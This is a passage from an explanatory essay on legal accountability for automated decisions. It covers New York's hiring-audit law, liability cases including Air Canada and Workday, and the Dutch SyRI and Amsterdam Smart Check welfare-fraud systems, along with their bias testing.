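The method would catch an official who quietly applied a harsher rule to one applicant, but not the lender by the river, which applies the same postcode rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues point out that similar proofs can establish other properties of a rule, such as that it ignores a certain input, but someone has to specify the property first. The proof also does not show that the data are correct. If the bank recorded the woman's income wrongly, it could still prove that it had applied its rule correctly to the income it recorded.

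### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

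$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

In an invented example, a tool screens 1,000 candidates for interviews.

| Group | Candidates | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 84 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 200 | 58 | 29% | 0.97 |
| Black women | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.50 |

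An auditor who compared only women with men would get a ratio of 0.83, and one who compared only black with white candidates would get the same. Both figures are above the four-fifths mark, although the tool selects black women half as often as white men. The law therefore also requires auditors to calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Half the men and half the women might score above the median, for a perfect ratio of 1.00, even if nearly everyone in the top 5 per cent is a man. An employer that interviewed only the top 5 per cent would then see almost no women.

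The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied, although it may face a discrimination claim under other laws. The audit does not cover age or disability.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. Employers that published neither may still have complied, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, and they do not have to disclose their decision. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance. An employer with a poor ratio also has an incentive to decide that the law does not apply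 to it, so the published ratios may be better than average.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law and can impose fines of up to 1,500 dollars per violation, with each day counting separately. An audit published by the state comptroller's office in December 2025 found that the department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline to test how it handled complaints about hiring software, about three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

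The complaint-based system unsurprisingly produced few complaints. A candidate can complain that an employer has no audit only if she knows that software screened her, and an employer that ignores the law will not have sent her the notice telling her so.

### Who answers when nobody can explain the output

In simple cases, an organisation is liable for what the software it uses does, and the court does not need to know why the software did it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal had to establish what the chatbot had told Moffatt and what the airline's real policy was, but not why the chatbot had got it wrong.

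Opacity matters more when the injured person has to prove that someone was careless, or that a particular feature of a system caused the harm. If nobody can explain the output, whoever has the burden of proof will probably lose, so the law can settle many of these cases by deciding who has that burden.

The European Court of Justice shifted the burden of proof for opaque pay systems in 1989, long before machine learning became common. Men at the Danish company Danfoss earned 6.85 per cent more on average than women, and employees could not tell how the company had calculated their individual pay supplements. The court ruled that when a pay system completely lacks transparency and a fairly large sample shows that women earn less, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. This gives the employer a reason to make the system clearer, since it loses if it cannot account for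 the difference. Employees still need figures for a large group, which is another reason to make organisations publish them.

Under American employment law, someone who brings a disparate-impact claim normally has to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, but may challenge a decision-making process as a whole if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. This exception could help a candidate rejected by a neural network, because the network combines all its inputs.

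The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. But the directive covers only death, injury and damage to property or data, so someone whose only harm was an unfair loan refusal could not use it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

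### The case against Workday

Hiring software makes it harder to decide whom to sue, because the employer can blame the vendor and the vendor can say it only supplied a tool. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the vendor Workday. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026).

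Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, since they had plausibly delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes this decision partly to a wish to avoid loopholes in liability. Workday had not employed the plaintiff or rejected him in its own name, and the court found no support for treating it as an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates. The judge rejected claims that Workday had intended to discriminate, so the case is about disparate impact.

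In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged a unified policy of using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. More than 15,000 people joined. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two appeals courts elsewhere had held, but the judge disagreed in March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). In June she let the plaintiffs argue that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

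None of these rulings required an explanation of how the software ranked anyone, but the plaintiffs do need evidence that it affected them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November in which Workday challenges this part of the case. The company argues that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Customers switch on and configure the features, and Workday maintains that it made none of the decisions. It adds that the data obtained for the case do not include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age.

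Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This point is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail whatever software the employer uses. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. A list of rejections therefore cannot show whether the tools discriminate. Testing that would require success rates by age for large numbers of applicants, with and without the tools.

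The court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins because nobody recorded the applicants' ages or can show who was scored, it will have benefited from gaps in the evidence that the applicants could not have prevented. Requiring vendors and employers to keep these records would help future claimants more than a right to an explanation of each rejection.

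### Developers of general-purpose models

Employees sometimes know things that applicants cannot find out. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article first published in 2019, Katyal (2026) argues that companies use intellectual property to hide civil-rights problems. She recommends impact statements, codes of conduct and protection for whistleblowers.

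Several states now apply similar measures to companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks and give developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

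These laws mainly cover catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon. If the bank replaced its network with one of these models, the developer's safety framework would probably not help the woman find out whether the model treats applicants from her postcode fairly. The bank would have to test that itself, using its own applicants and instructions to the model.

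## Two Dutch welfare systems, one secret and one open

Two attempts to detect welfare fraud in the Netherlands show the results of withholding these safeguards and of applying them together. The national government kept secret how its system, SyRI, worked, and a court struck down the system's legal basis in 2020. Amsterdam disclosed how its system, Smart Check, worked, tested it for bias, and stopped it in 2023 without a court order.

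### What SyRI joined and what the government withheld

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) selected people and companies for investigation into benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Municipalities, the tax authority, the immigration service and other public bodies could ask the Minister of Social Affairs to use it in a joint project. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) lists the 17 categories of data that the law allowed these bodies to combine, including data on work, fines, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits and health insurance. The judges found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that these categories did not cover.

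A government agency combined the files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and ran the records through a risk model. The model gave points for each indicator of fraud, and more points for rarer ones. If a record's total passed a threshold, the agency decoded the record and sent it to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided whether the case deserved a "risk report". The public bodies in the project could then investigate. The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost* reports that the system flagged 1,263 addresses in Rotterdam as suspicious.

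The government did not disclose the model, its indicators or the data it used in any particular project. It argued that people would change their behaviour if they knew the indicators. It gave parliament only a few examples, such as someone who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles in a short time. Officials had to announce each project in the Government Gazette, but they did not have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a risk report about them, so people could find out about a report only by asking.

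The government described SyRI's model as a simple decision tree. If so, SyRI resembled COMPAS, a model that people could have followed if its owner had published it. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had associated SyRI with deep learning. The court could not determine what SyRI was, because the government would not show it the model either. For the purposes of the case, the court accepted that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but it found that the law allowed SyRI to do so.

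### How far the ruling turned on secrecy

Civil-society organisations and two writers sued, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and that the provisions on SyRI therefore had no binding effect.

The court accepted that welfare fraud was a serious problem and that the government should use new technology against it. But it held that the law did not let anyone check whether the intrusion into people's lives was justified. People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report without knowing what had produced it. Officials had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. It did not find that this had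 happened, because nobody outside the government could test for it. The analysts' review did not reassure the judges, because the analysts' selection method was also secret.

The court ruled against SyRI mainly because of its secrecy, but also because each public body decided for itself whether its data were necessary and no independent party reviewed the combined data before a project began. The court wrote that the law needed either insight into the model or other safeguards to compensate, so a secret model with strong independent checks might have been lawful. The claimants won without learning how SyRI worked, because the court refused to order the government to disclose the models from two projects. One reason for the refusal was that the claimants could ask for the models in a separate administrative procedure.

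*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Zuiderveen Borgesius and Van Bekkum, 2021) concludes that the ruling gives little guidance on automated fraud detection in general, because it is limited to the circumstances of the case. The government soon proposed new legislation, which *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Fahy and van Hoboken, 2021) describes as arguably more invasive.

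### An interpretable model with 15 inputs

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that it could do better. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the result, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project.

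When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. In more than half of these investigations, they find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people but find problems in a larger share of cases. The city projected that the system would save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

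The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that, in its basic form, adds up a separate contribution from each input. Staff can then see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised the score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

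The training data came from 3,400 earlier investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the label was partly a matter of opinion. The model could therefore learn the caseworkers' prejudices even without data on anyone's nationality.

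### The first bias test

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
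| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30 per cent worse. But this understated the disparity among applicants who needed no investigation, where the model flagged non-Dutch people 70 per cent more often than Dutch people. On the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake.

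The model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city then tested its caseworkers too, which few organisations do. They had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Reweighting the data

The team tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. In an invented example, investigators labelled 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. The team could count each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, which makes 50 in each group. It would swap these weights for the applicants labelled as not worth investigating. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to rely on inputs that reveal it.

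This worked on the measure the city had chosen, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the proportion of their flags that were wrong grew substantially, as expected when the groups have different rates of applications that merit investigation. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

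The city published a description of Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, in the national register of government algorithms. *Researchworthiness* stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than staff did. One employee would check every application the model flagged, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

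### The objections of welfare recipients

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to leave out some that might cause bias, such as age, but they opposed the system itself.

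In March 2022, before the city had seen the first bias results, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city now presents the council's "valuable input" as an example of public participation, without mentioning that the council had asked it to stop.

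Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect people who belonged to several groups at once, such as migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

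The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the system probably flagged too many applications because the training data contained a far higher share of cases worth investigating than ordinary applications do, which made the threshold of 0.56 too low. Raising it would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, because 1,600 applications include only a limited number of wrongful flags in each group.

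The project team wanted about another year to refine the model, but its manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city could not be sure it was not discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the project. The city estimates that it spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for Deloitte.

### What found the fault

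Outcome testing revealed the bias every time. The published accounts do not describe the model's explanations revealing any of it. The 15 inputs looked sensible, and a breakdown of one person's score could not have shown how often the model was wrong about women. Even afterwards, the city did not learn from its interpretable model why the bias had reversed.

The readable design still had some value because it let the Participation Council object to specific inputs and let reporters see how the model would score an invented applicant.

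Openness allowed outsiders to check the city's work. Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in January 2023 and received them at once, after fighting for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports writes that it knows of no earlier arrangement like this. The tests confirmed the city's main findings and showed that the model also wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not looked for. But the journalists had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own results.

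These outside tests came after the pilot had ended, so they did not cause the decision to stop. The city had enough evidence from its own monitoring, and Groot Wassink had the authority to act on it. Openness probably made it harder for him to continue the pilot. He later told the council that he would have struggled to justify a pilot with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never checked whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. In 2023 the journalists found that the model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

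Amsterdam gave Smart Check's failure less prominence than the advantages it had expected before the pilot. The system's Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still lists those advantages and omits the pilot's results.

### A process that worked, or the wrong purpose

On one reading, this is how responsible development should go. Amsterdam set out what the model had to achieve, tried it on a limited number of people, found that it failed, and dropped it before it could affect tens of thousands. SyRI's opponents needed almost two years in court to stop a system that nobody outside the government could test. The city also learned that its caseworkers were biased, which it might not have measured otherwise.

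But the city then returned to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that this too meant choosing a biased process. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. An unfinished draft letter from 2024, the City of Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, lists the remaining safeguards: a second employee checks each decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the department does not ask about religion or origin. None of these would show whether caseworkers still wrongly flag women more often. The draft also reports only four complaints registered as discrimination since 2020, but this is weak evidence against bias because applicants see only their own cases.

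Even an accurate and unbiased model would not have satisfied critics of the whole project. De Zwart thinks it is wrong to judge people by data on other people's past behaviour, and the Participation Council objected to running every applicant through an algorithm when so few commit fraud. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing discrimination requires addressing its deeper causes, because people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

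The pilot's results show only that this model failed, so they cannot settle this disagreement, but they do strengthen the critics' case about procedure. The city asked welfare recipients how to improve the system but gave them no power to reject it, and it informed elected councillors only in the month it planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a councillor, argues that the councillors should first have debated what kind of profiling the city considers justified.

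De Zwart suggests that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That system might be biased too, but the people it wrongly picked out would probably get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.
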